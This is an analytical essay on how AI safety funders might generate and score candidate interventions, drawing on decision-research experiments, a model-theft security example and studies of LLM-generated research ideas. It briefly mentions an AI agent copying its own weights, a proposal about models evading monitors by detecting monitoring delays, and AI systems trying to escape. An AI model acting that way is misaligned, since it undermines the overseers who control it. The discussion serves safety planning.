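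Other studies of AI systems also find no universal ratio. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using the same computing power on maths and science questions. A model could solve a problem many times and give its most common answer, or solve it fewer times and check each solution repeatedly. On a set of school competition problems, checking needed eight times as much computing power to match the accuracy of the most common answer. Once there was enough computing power for checking to give better results, the best number of solutions grew 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the best number of checks per solution. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, argues that when checking takes far more resources than generating, the number of checks limits the rate of discovery. If an idea takes an hour to write down and 40 hours to assess, halving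 the writing time lets a team handle only about 1% more ideas.

Computers can't check most AI safety interventions the way they can check answers to maths problems. The funder's "thorough check" is just a better opinion, so if she suspects that it would often reject good ideas, her threshold should be less strict than the equation implies.

### The claim that searching deserves most of the effort

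*How Important is Exploration and Prioritization?* (written in 2022, published in 2025) claims that people trying to do as much good as possible should spend more than half their effort searching for new projects instead of working on known ones. Its author gives this claim a 45% chance of being true, and a 20% chance of being true mainly for the reason the report gives.

Some algebra helps to explain why the claim needs such extreme assumptions. If a funder spends a share s of her time searching and the rest on the best project she finds, and projects follow a Pareto distribution, the value of her best find grows roughly as s^(1/α). Her total is then proportional to

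s^(1/α) × (1 − s)

which is highest when s = 1 ÷ (1 + α). That is 25% if α is 3 and 40% if α is 1.5. It exceeds half only if α is below 1, where the distribution has an infinite average. The report does use Pareto distributions with infinite averages to approximate the impact of projects, although the author gives only a 40% probability that impact resembles a Pareto distribution at all. With the values of α that fit 80,000 Hours' guess, the best share for searching is between 23% and 38%. Even this is generous, because the algebra assumes that the funder starts with no projects and learns the exact value of each one as soon as she finds it.

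If k projects look equally good and their values are unrelated, the author recommends dividing effort into k + 1 equal parts, devoting one part to evaluating each project and the last to working on the winner. With nine projects, 90% of the effort would go into evaluation. If the projects' values are strongly correlated, the share for doing the work should rise to something like 1/√k or 1/log k. For 100 projects, that would be about 10% or 22%, instead of 1%. This assumes that evaluation can identify the project that will turn out best, which the author calls "quite an unrealistic assumption".

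The author estimates that the effective altruism community spends 9 to 12% of its resources on cause prioritisation. That share isn't directly comparable with the recommended 50%, because it is a poor guide to how much time anyone spends looking for new projects. Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problems, such as pandemics and factory farming, and someone can do a great deal of it without finding a new intervention. The author also estimates that Google used 10 to 30% of the computing power for T5, an early language model, to try out designs at a smaller scale, where each trial was informative and took little computing power.

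The author acknowledges that the report ignores the chance that a project does harm, and mostly ignores diminishing returns as more people join a project. It leaves out the case where impact is lognormal, which the author says exaggerates the importance of searching. It treats projects as pure work, although people often learn about better options while doing something else. It also ignores other people, whose presence could justify more or less searching, because a funder who publishes her findings helps everyone and can also use what others have published. In 2025 the author no longer necessarily endorsed all the conclusions. The claims are best read as hypotheses, and the most useful part of the report may be its list of what they depend on.

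### Neglected or just hard?

Sam Hilton, who had run the effective altruism community in London and then worked on policy for future generations in the UK Parliament, argued in 2020 that hardly anyone was researching which causes to prioritise. In *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, he scored the effective altruism community out of ten on five kinds of research. He gave it 5 for basic investigation and comparison of many causes, 0 for asking how priorities change under different moral views, 2 for advising people who have political power or influence instead of money, 1 for studying interventions that randomised trials can't test, and 6 for practical work on improving the long-term future, for a total of 14 out of 50. The scores are his impressions, formed mainly from organisations' websites and published plans.

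Hilton gives four reasons for the gap. A new research group can't easily show how its findings would change anything, because it has no money to move and no audience to persuade. Existing organisations seem to be doing the work already, which puts off newcomers and funders, but many of those organisations have settled on their own priorities and stopped comparing. The work is difficult, since it draws on ethics, economics, history and more. Finally, most funders have already chosen a cause. He thinks all four can be overcome. Some of the best research seems to be posts by individuals on the EA Forum, which gives him the most hope that the work is feasible.

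Several readers agreed that there had been little progress but thought this was mainly because the work is hard. One pointed out that several organisations already spent much of their time on it, and that comparisons are very uncertain because people disagree about the facts and the ethics. Another said that AI Impacts, a research group that began by comparing causes, had tried to compare interventions within AI safety but found far less published work to build on than in global health. The group decided that it first had to study how quickly AI was likely to develop.

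An economist at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, raised the different objection that people who start listing and ranking causes usually conclude that this isn't the most helpful method. The economist said it is often better to build a simple model of the world that includes all the available options and see how much good each combination does, as climate economists do when they weigh growth against emissions. If so, Hilton may have missed some of the research because it didn't look like a ranked list. But such a model contains only the options that somebody has put into it, so it is better for scoring options than for generating them.

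Hilton replied that if difficulty were the explanation, research on AI strategy should have been slow as well, but it had moved much faster. He also noted that some groups had narrowed their work because of funding or because they were satisfied with their conclusions. Neither side had data to settle the matter, and both could be right, since hard problems tend to be neglected.

For a funder, the dispute is about c in Weitzman's equation. Good ideas should still be easy to find if few people have looked, but each new one takes more effort if many have looked and failed. When c doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the level at which the funder should stop searching falls from 2.3 to 1.6 for the exponential distribution and from 10 to 5 for the Pareto. She doesn't have to decide in advance who is right, because a few weeks of searching will give her an estimate of c for her own subject, which is more useful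 than a score for the whole community.

### Splitting 100 weeks

A hypothetical research team has 100 weeks and a list of ten candidate projects. Thinking of a new candidate takes one week, and so does each assessment. The team spends its remaining weeks on the candidate with the highest average score. A week of work on an average candidate is worth 1, a single assessment has a ρ of 0.5, assessors' errors are independent, and new candidates are as good on average as the listed ones.

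Under the *narrow* assumptions, true values are normal with a standard deviation of half the average. Under the *wide* ones they are lognormal, the top 2.5% are worth 25 times the average, and errors work in multiples. These are the expected totals:

| Plan | Weeks generating | Weeks scoring | Weeks doing | Total if narrow | Total if wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a listed candidate at random | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
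| Score the ten once | 0 | 10 | 90 | 125 | 351 |
| Score the ten twice | 0 | 20 | 80 | 119 | 395 |
| Add three, score all 13 twice | 3 | 26 | 71 | 108 | 409 |
| Add 20, score all 30 once | 20 | 30 | 50 | 76 | 325 |

If the interventions' values fall in a narrow range, the team should score its list once and then start work. If the range is wide, the team should spend nearly three times as long on scoring but only about three weeks on new ideas, and those three weeks add less than 4% to the total. Finding a new candidate and assessing it twice takes three weeks, whereas the first ten took no time to find. A large search does worse than no search under both sets of assumptions. This is a good argument for a fixed list, at least for a small team that will carry out the project itself.

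The answer changes if the 100 weeks of research will guide a much larger budget. A funder with $40 million to give away loses almost nothing by using all 100 weeks to choose, so she can ignore the "doing" column and consider only the value of the project she picks. If values are narrow, her best plan is to add 12 candidates and score all 22 four times, which uses 12 weeks for generating and 88 for scoring. Adding candidates is still hardly worth the trouble, because the chosen project is then worth 1.72 times the average, compared with 1.67 if she scores only the original ten, ten times each.

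If the candidates vary widely in value, she should spend 17 weeks generating 17 more and 81 weeks scoring all 27 three times each. The chosen project is then worth about 10.2 times the average, compared with 6.8 times if she keeps to the original ten. On a $40 million budget, the 17 weeks of generating improve the result by half. If her assessors share some of their errors, scoring each of the original ten candidates ten times is worth less than calculated here, and she should shift more of the 81 scoring weeks to finding new candidates.

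## Methods for producing new candidates

A funder who sets aside 17 weeks to find 17 new candidates could ask her colleagues to write down whatever comes to mind. They would probably produce a few good ideas and miss many more without realising it, as students did when psychologists at the University of Oklahoma asked them how to solve the campus parking shortage.

### What comes to mind unaided

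*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reviews six years of such experiments. The students had unlimited time and wrote down every action they could think of. The researchers arranged the possible actions in a tree, from broad categories down to specific proposals, and asked other people to rate them on a scale where the best scored 100. The typical student listed 11 actions, including two or three of the 25 in the tree that scored above 45. Nearly two-thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. Only 7% suggested improving the local trolley and transit services, the highest-rated action.

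Students who could earn up to $1 for each good action did no better than unpaid students, and those who came back a week later mostly added variations on what they had already written. Students typically guessed that they had missed about three good actions. Gettys compares the problem to high blood pressure, because the patient doesn't notice it. A funder therefore can't rely on her colleagues' feeling that they have thought of everything.

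Past experience partly determines which options occur to people. Morris, Phillips and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,972 participants for *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. In one, people imagined having just had dental surgery and needing to choose a dinner that was dry, seedless and easy to chew. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were ones they liked more than average, but only 49% suited the restrictions better than average. They still chose sensibly from those foods, and 85% of their final choices suited the restrictions.

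Other experiments attached random payments to the names of the months, then asked people to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Months that had paid well came to mind more often, although the payments had nothing to do with the new question. The effect was small. The odds of coming to mind were roughly 25% to 40% higher for the best-paying month than for the worst-paying one.

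Relying on past success works well for low-stakes, frequent choices, such as what to have for dinner. In simulations of such choices with 1,000 possible actions, Morris and colleagues found that it was usually best to consider between two and twelve actions that had worked well before and ignore the rest. They explicitly excluded decisions that people make only once in their lives, and dividing $40 million among safety projects is closer to those. Zhang (2025) suggests that a chess player's ideas in a new position may come from moves that worked in similar games. For a safety researcher, the equivalent may be projects that won grants or led to papers, and those are probably on the list already.

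Listing more options can turn up a better one, but people may not choose it. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, gave 141 students six minutes on each of three problems: city parking, raising money for a children's charity and saving energy at home. In two of the three problems, students who listed more options had a better best option. In two, the average quality of their other options was lower. The number of options did not correlate significantly with the quality of the option they finally chose. This fits the formula for the gain from searching, in which a longer list helps little if someone can't tell which item is best.

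### Taking objectives one at a time

The four methods below all direct people's attention to options they would not usually consider. To compare the methods, suppose the funder wants to stop anyone from stealing the parameters of a leading AI model, since a thief could run the model without its safeguards. The resulting candidates only illustrate how the methods work, and security specialists have probably thought of most of them.

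Keeney (2021) recommends that decision-makers list all their objectives before they create any alternatives. The objectives then serve as prompts. The funder takes one, ignores the others, and writes down everything that might achieve it, however expensive or inconvenient. Only after going through the whole list does she look for ways to combine or repair the results. For model theft, she might proceed like this:

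- *Notice a theft quickly.* The company could store decoy model files that nobody has any reason to open, with an alarm that goes off if somebody does.
- *Make a stolen copy less useful.* The model could run only on chips that hold a secret key.
- *Let researchers keep working.* Most staff could use the model through an internal service, so that they never need a copy.

Someone who thought only about "security" might never think of the third idea, because it starts from staff convenience. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) tested different prompts in five studies of important personal decisions. As the title indicates, they favour objectives as prompts.

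The parking experiments help explain why such prompts might work. After students said they had run out of ideas, the researchers gave some of them general strategies, asking in effect how to get more parking without building more spaces. Others received specific examples, such as painting the lines closer together, and had to think of something similar. The general prompts led to ideas in an average of 1.7 new categories out of six, compared with 0.5 for the examples. An objective is also a general prompt. However, a funder writing her own objectives doesn't know which ones will lead to more solutions, whereas the researchers knew which strategies would, because they already had a full tree of solutions when they ran this experiment.

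A funder who lists her objectives will leave some out. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which people omitted nearly half of the objectives that they later recognised as relevant, and rated the omitted ones almost as important as those they had listed. Using the list to prompt for new interventions can therefore miss those that serve an unlisted objective. To reduce these omissions, the funder can ask several people to list objectives separately, merge the lists, and let everyone tick the ones that matter, since people recognise an objective more easily than they recall it.

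### Dropping a shared assumption

Existing proposals often share assumptions that nobody chose deliberately. To find them, the funder lists what each proposal takes for granted and marks anything that appears in most of the lists. She then supposes that one of these assumptions is false, or that somebody could make it false, and asks what would become possible.

| Shared assumption | Candidate that drops it |
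|---|---|
| One company holds the complete model | Two organisations each hold part of the parameters, and neither can run the model alone |
| The company that trained the model sets its own security rules | An insurer covers the losses from a theft and sets the rules |
| Protection ends once a thief has a copy | Cloud companies agree in advance how to look for a stolen model on their machines and shut it down |
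| Companies keep every model they train | Companies delete models they no longer use |

Some of these candidates are probably bad. Splitting a model between two organisations could make it very slow, and an insurer would struggle to set a price with hardly any record of past claims. Proposals often share an assumption because it is true, so most attempts to drop one will fail.

The funder can discard many of the failures with little effort by writing a short account of how each candidate would reduce the risk, looking for the point where the account fails, and trying to repair it. For some kinds of proposal, people already know where that point tends to be. A plan to isolate a dangerous AI system, for example, has to restrict the system's effects on the outside world to a few chosen channels and still let it do something valuable through them. A plan that achieves only one of these isn't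 worth scoring.

A related technique is to recombine the components of existing proposals. Five proposals with four components each give 160 pairs of components from different proposals. At a minute per pair, the funder could look at all of them in under three hours. Nearly all the pairs will be useless, and every part will be one that somebody has already thought of.

One of Gettys's experiments suggests that questioning an assumption can help people who have inherited someone else's ideas. Participants had to guess what kind of place might have unusual smells, short visits and business hours. Those who first saw the suggestion "bakery" tended to think of restaurants and flower shops, while those who saw "dump" thought of chemical plants and sewage works. The researchers then asked people to find an answer that fitted the facts for a different reason. Among those who managed it, the bias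 nearly disappeared.

The hardest assumptions to find are those the funder shares with everyone whose proposals she reads, because they seem too obvious to write down. A lawyer or a hospital manager may spot them more easily than another AI researcher would.

### Working back from a failure

Another way to find candidates is to start with a harm and work backwards, asking at each step what had to happen just before. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to attack a hospital's computers. Before the attack, they ran the model on rented machines. Before that, they copied its parameters out of the AI company's network, using an engineer's account to open the files. To get into the account, they had to trick the engineer into revealing a password.

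At each of these five steps, the funder asks who could make the event less likely, who could notice it, who could stop it and who could limit the damage. This gives 20 questions, and the answers involve people whom a list of AI security projects might omit. Firms that rent out computers could check who is behind a large order. The hospital could practise working without its computers. The company's network team could limit how much data leaves the building each day. If the parameters take up a terabyte and the limit is ten gigabytes a day, copying them out takes 100 days, which gives the company time to notice.

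None of the experiments described here tested this method, but one reveals a likely weakness. Gettys's team asked people to write a story about a young man who takes over his father's car dealership. Some had to explain the dealership's success or failure by his personality, and others by the state of the economy. Everyone then wrote at least five alternative stories. People who had started with his personality kept returning to it and tended to ignore the economy.

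A funder who starts her story with a stolen password will probably keep thinking about outsiders and passwords. She may overlook an employee who takes a copy of the model's parameters, or an AI agent that copies its own. It would be better if several people wrote separate stories, each starting from a different cause, before anyone compared them. The method also works poorly for gradual harms, such as people slowly losing the skill to check what AI systems produce, because there is no single event to work back from.

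### Borrowing from other fields

Many fields have had to protect something valuable that many people handle every day. To use their experience, the funder describes her problem without mentioning AI, finds people who have faced it, and asks what they do. She then states the general principle behind their solution and applies it to her own case.

Film studios put a different hidden mark on each advance copy of a film, so that a leaked copy reveals who received it. The principle is to make copies distinguishable. An AI company could apply this by giving each team a slightly different version of the model, so that a stolen copy would show which team's version the thief took.

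The principle is worth stating explicitly because people are bad at extracting it from examples. Most people have squeezed one more book onto a full shelf, but only 10% of the students in the parking experiments thought of making the spaces narrower. Even when given that example, most students couldn't think of related ideas, such as parking small cars separately from large ones. Similarly, if a funder gives her colleagues a description of bank security, they may just add the word "model" to the bank's solutions.

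She also has to check where the comparison fails. Nuclear plants regularly compare their records with the material they hold, and investigate if any is missing. A thief who copies a model leaves the original behind, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. The company would have to count the copies or measure the data leaving its network.

Borrowing from another field mainly uncovers unlisted options, because somebody in that field has already had the idea. These options have the advantage of coming with some evidence about how well they work. Dropping an assumption is more likely to produce an unconceived option, which has no such evidence. Borrowing is least useful where AI has no close precedent. For example, banks have long experience of protecting gold from robbers, but none of guarding something that might try to escape, as an AI system might.

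### Alone first, then together

People usually apply these methods in meetings, which waste much of the participants' time. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) asked 44 students on a product design course to invent sports equipment and household goods for students. They compared two arrangements, and every student tried both. In one, groups of four worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, each person worked alone for ten minutes before the four spent 20 minutes together.

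Starting alone produced about three times as many ideas, and they were better on average. The average advantage was only 0.25 to 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, but the ratings were so close together that this equalled about 30 places in a ranking of 100. The advantage was larger among the five best ideas from each group. At least 20 business students rated each idea's commercial value, and at least 44 potential customers said how likely they were to buy the product, so the result doesn't depend on one judge's taste.

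In a meeting, only one person can speak at a time. Some people also keep quiet because they fear criticism, and others leave the work to their colleagues. Ideas that built on the previous one were worse on average than those that didn't, which counts against the claim by supporters of brainstorming that people improve on one another's suggestions.

Girotra's published paper reports that the best ideas came from groups whose members started alone. It found no strong evidence that results varied more in pure brainstorming groups. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* instead quotes Girotra as saying that the very best idea requires a pure brainstorming group, because its results vary more. The paper is the better guide because it gives the data and the tests.

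Gettys also found that two people working together on the parking problem did no better than one person alone, while the combined lists of two people working separately were clearly better. When pairs exchanged ideas by computer, with each participant believing that the suggestions came from a program, they scored about 7% higher than the combined lists. The difference wasn't significant, and most of their extra ideas were minor variations.

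The funder should collect ideas in writing before anyone meets. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Group Dynamics May Be Killing Innovation* reports that Ulrich likes precise instructions, such as asking each person for at least ten ideas by Wednesday. People should write their ideas before they see the existing list, which could influence them as "bakery" did, and as the preliminary list may have done in the 2026 workshop on AI security. The funder should also keep each person's list, including duplicates, because she needs them to estimate how many ideas are still missing.

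People who did not propose the candidates should score them. When groups in Girotra's experiment ranked their own best ideas, their rankings had a correlation below 0.2 with independent ratings. Groups whose members had first worked alone did better than other groups, and individuals ranking their own ideas did better still, but none did well. If the ideas' values follow a normal distribution, a funder using scores with a correlation of 0.2 gains only a fifth of what she would gain from perfect scoring.

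### From parking spaces to AI safety

Most of this evidence comes from students or people recruited online, who thought about dinner, parking, household products or their own lives, often for less than an hour. A research direction may take months to explain and perhaps years to judge, whereas a product idea fits into 50 words and a student can tell immediately whether she would buy it.

Experts can still miss most of the options, though they may miss fewer than novices do. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could attract and keep good students, a subject they knew well. Together, the students proposed 180 distinct actions. Each student covered at least four of the five broad categories, but the average student proposed only 26 of the 180 actions, or 14%. The pattern was similar for business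 ideas, where students found most of the categories but few of the individual ventures. A single expert can probably name the main fields of AI safety, but not most of the projects that her colleagues would suggest.

The graduates still did much better than earlier groups of undergraduates, but knowledge of the subject may not have been the reason. When asked how a foreign student with no money and no right to work could get by, a problem where they had no special knowledge, they found eight kinds of solution on average, against the undergraduates' five. They also scored almost twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, which measures *divergent thinking*, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. With 12 people in each group, the experiment can't separate this ability from other differences between graduates and undergraduates. But Del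 Missier and colleagues found that a similar test explained a further 14% to 19% of the variation in how many options people listed, after allowing for memory, intelligence and knowledge of the subject. In other studies that Gettys reviews, car mechanics suggested about as many explanations for a fault as people with no training.

A funder should expect experts to overlook things too, so she has reason to invite people who are good at producing varied ideas as well as people who know the field. The case for writing alone first also applies fairly well, because only one person can speak at a time whatever the subject. The finding about building on other people's ideas applies poorly, because a student improving the previous speaker's idea for a water bottle has had only a few seconds to think, whereas a researcher may spend a year extending an earlier result, and much of science advances that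 way. The exact figures, such as three times as many ideas, apply only to the tasks on which they were measured.

The graduates typically needed about 90 minutes to produce their first 30 suggestions, including duplicates. If AI safety is even roughly similar, thinking of a candidate takes minutes, and most of the week budgeted for each one in the earlier calculation would go into working out who would carry it out, what it would cost and how it would reduce risk.

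### New or renamed?

A long list of ideas always contains repeats, and some are hard to recognise because people in different fields use different words. Girotra and colleagues needed to know how closely each product idea resembled the one before it. Three judges classified every sports product by its type, the sport it was for and its main benefit, then counted how many of the three matched. Interventions need different attributes, but the same count works. Suitable ones are who acts, what they change, and which step towards the harm this affects:

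| Candidate | Who acts | What they change | Step affected | Matches with decoy files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy model files | The company | Adds fake files with alarms | Opening the files | – |
| Honeypot checkpoints | The company | Adds fake files with alarms | Opening the files | 3 |
| Two-person access | The company | Requires a second person's approval | Opening the files | 2 |
| Checks on large computer rentals | Cloud firms | Verify who the customer is | Running the model | 0 |

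"Honeypot checkpoints" is a more technical name for decoy files, since a honeypot is a trap for intruders and a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model. Two-person access is a different intervention that protects the same step. Someone other than the proposer should fill in the table in plain words, because the proposer's vocabulary can make an old idea look original. Different ideas can also share a name, as when one person proposing "audits" means testing the model and another means inspecting the company's locks and passwords.

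The count depends on how finely the funder divides each attribute. When she is unsure whether to count two interventions separately, she can ask whether one would still be worth funding if someone had already paid for the other in full. For example, a company with plenty of decoy files has no use for honeypot checkpoints, but it could still benefit from two-person access.

Engelmann and Gettys had two people look for duplicates independently and merged two suggestions only when both agreed they were the same. This rule leaves some repeats on the list, which leads to a few unnecessary assessments, but it rarely discards a distinct idea. It also makes the list look less complete than it is, because an unrecognised repeat is counted as an idea that only one person suggested.

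Someone may already have thought of an idea that is new to the funder's list. Before she calls it unconceived, she should search for the table's description of it rather than its name, and ask someone in the field most likely to have tried it whether they have and, if so, whether it worked.

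## Using AI models to propose interventions

A person may take hours to think of and describe a candidate intervention, whereas a language model can write one in seconds. A funder could ask a model for thousands of candidates and keep only the best. Researchers have tested this approach mostly on scientific ideas. The model in the earliest large test is long out of date, but the test shows how the method works and which steps are expensive.

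### From 4,000 ideas to a shortlist

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ideas from 49 researchers who study how computers process language. Each idea had to propose a better way of instructing language models, on one of seven topics that included safety. The procedure had five steps:

1. The model searched a database for up to 120 papers on the topic and ranked them.
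2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Each prompt contained six examples, ten of the higher-ranked papers and the titles of earlier ideas, with a request not to repeat them.
3. A program turned each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The team discarded any idea that was too similar to an earlier one.
4. The model compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, and an idea gained a point for each win.
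5. Researchers scored the top proposals and the human ones without knowing which were which.

The first four steps take mostly computing time. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas remained after the third step, and towards the end nearly every new idea repeated an old one. By comparison, Kornish and Ulrich's students produced 220 different business ideas in 232 attempts. The two teams defined repeats differently and the research topics were narrower, but the gap is probably too large for these differences to explain fully.

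The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The two groups scored about the same for feasibility and overall quality. The researchers who wrote the human ideas may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. The model was poor at selecting the best of its own proposals. When one of the team chose 49 proposals from the same pool, only 17 matched the model's selection, and the team member's set had an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the model's.

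### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A year later, the same team tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. Of these ideas, 24 came from the model and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of about 103 hours each, and each wrote a short paper that other researchers reviewed blind.

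| Average overall score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, including novelty. This shows that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas when they had only written proposals to judge, which is usually all a funder has when choosing interventions. The experiment doesn't show that the human ideas were better, because the final difference between the groups was not significant.

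Using the model to propose ideas saves money on a step that was already much cheaper than finding out which ideas work. The team's rates of pay give a rough estimate of the costs. Paying researchers $300 per idea for 200 ideas would cost $60,000, and the model saves nearly all of that. Three reviews of each idea would take about 320 hours and cost $15,000. Carrying out all 200 would take more than 20,000 hours and cost about $530,000, before computing costs.

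### How varied are current models' ideas?

Newer models repeat themselves less, at least when given a specific problem. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, took the puzzles behind recent scientific papers and asked 26 models for hypotheses. Models that answer immediately tended to propose similar ones, but those that reason first were about as varied as the papers' human authors. More than 5,000 of those authors rated the models' hypotheses. Ratings were lowest in social science, by a small margin, which is a mild warning for anyone who wants policy ideas.

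Models seem to explore less widely when they also choose the question. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) collected 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 12 fields. Each run began with five related papers, and most of the systems could search for more. The ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas, and they stayed closer to the five papers than later human work did. They were narrower than the human papers in every field except mathematics. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the strongest, GPT-5.4, had the least varied ideas. The gap was about a third smaller when comparing ideas from different models, so a funder should use several models.

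Models also tend to favour ideas that connect separate bodies of work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were of this kind, compared with 12% of the human ideas. This tendency could help a funder who wants unlisted options from other fields, such as the near-miss scheme, which might come from a journal on industrial accidents. It would help less with finding unnoticed failures or questioning shared assumptions.

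A harder test is whether a model can arrive at an idea before its human authors publish it. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) tests this on 87 recent papers with a version of Twenty Questions. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the unknown idea and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which has seen a summary of the paper, picks an answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability of p, the answer provides −log₂ p bits of information, so an answer with a probability of one in eight provides 3 bits. A model that needs K bits in total would reach the idea unaided with a probability of at least 2^(−K).

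The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits. Picking one of three models at random for each attempt reduced this to 55.8, which guarantees only about a one in 60 million billion chance of reaching the idea. The true chance could be far higher, because the calculation ignores other routes to the same idea. A model can also have good ideas without reaching that one, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating a low bit count as a requirement for useful work. The gain from combining models is more informative. The guaranteed chance rose by a factor of about 18,000 because different models did better on different papers.

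### Models that propose and test safety methods

Models have also proposed AI safety work directly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults in language models, including deception and *sycophancy* (going along with a user who is wrong). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Each copy had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes, see the model's scores on several public tests and try again. Altogether, the copies proposed 1,601 methods.

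The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each copy of the model cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favours the models, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores partly rewards luck. However, starting the models from a human idea did not improve their results.

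There were many methods, but they were not very varied. For sycophancy, 98% followed one published technique. A second version of the experiment accepted only proposals that another model judged novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas, and it did at least as well on the tests. It did worse in a separate audit of the trained model's behaviour, although the equivalent method for power-seeking did much better. Asking for novelty can therefore push models away from the standard literature, with mixed results.

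It isn't clear how much variety matters in this kind of search. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to improve a training program 100 times each. Between 84% and 96% of each model's proposals were new in detail, but only 22% to 48% changed a setting, or a combination of settings, that the model hadn't tried before. Those broader changes made up 37% of the proposals and produced 63% of the improvement. Timing may explain some of this, because early proposals are more likely to be new and improvements are usually easier to find early on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no link between the breadth of the search and its success.

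A funder who divides money between whole research areas would count the 1,601 methods as one candidate, or perhaps ten. The models could search thoroughly within interventions that somebody had already chosen because a computer scored every attempt.

### When candidates are almost free

Most interventions need human assessors. The mathematician Terence Tao said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Terence Tao* (2026), that AI has driven the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero", and that the bottleneck is now working out which ones are good.

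The funder with 100 weeks of research time can expect only a modest benefit from having a model propose candidates. When each new candidate took her a week and values varied widely, her best plan was to add 17 candidates to the ten she already had and score all 27 three times each, which made her choice worth about 10.2 times the average. If a model supplies equally good candidates without using any of her time, she can spend all 100 weeks on scoring. Her best plan is then to score about 50 candidates twice each, which makes her choice worth about 12 times the average. She should leave the rest unread, even if the model has written 4,000. Scoring 100 candidates once each would give a worse result, because she would more often mistake a bad idea for a good one.

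Assessing AI safety proposals is slow and unreliable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 of them. One was to investigate whether an AI model could evade its monitors more easily by noticing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, with four assigned to each, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took about 90 hours of their time. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussions, but fewer than a fifth of the comparisons met that standard.

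The funder might ask models to do the scoring too. Baig and colleagues tested this on 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one was clearly better. Other researchers agreed about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance.

Models seem particularly poor at judging novelty. In Bao and colleagues' study, one model rated AI-written hypotheses 6.67 out of 9 for novelty on average and the human authors' hypotheses 4.36, but the expert ratings did not support this preference. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that none of the models tested correctly identified an idea in the lowest of five novelty grades. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) compared six models under different instructions and formats and found their judgements highly unstable.

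Even a weak filter can help if it takes no effort to use. If a model's scores had a correlation of just 0.2 with true value, keeping the top 50 of 1,000 candidates would raise their average value by about 0.4 standard deviations before anyone had read one. But the filter may remove the unusual ideas the funder was looking for. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on scientists' preferences, and it predicted those preferences better than existing judges did. The scientists preferred probable, familiar hypotheses, especially ones that resembled their own work, so a model that copies their preferences would probably favour the same things.

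Model-generated candidates can also mislead the funder about how complete her list is. Models are trained on much of the literature that people use to compile such lists, so she can't treat a model's suggestions as an independent list. And when 95% of a model's ideas are duplicates, it may only mean that this model and prompt will produce few more new ideas, even if the list is still missing interventions.

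### Why mathematics is different

Models that are familiar with the literature have still found things that experts missed. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that Tao found models more helpful for searching known methods than for producing deep original ideas. Four months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he found it using Claude Fable 5.

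The conjecture is that if a rule turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication, and is reversible near every point, then it is reversible overall. The counterexample is a rule for lists of three numbers. It is reversible near every point, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same list, so the starting list cannot be recovered from the result.

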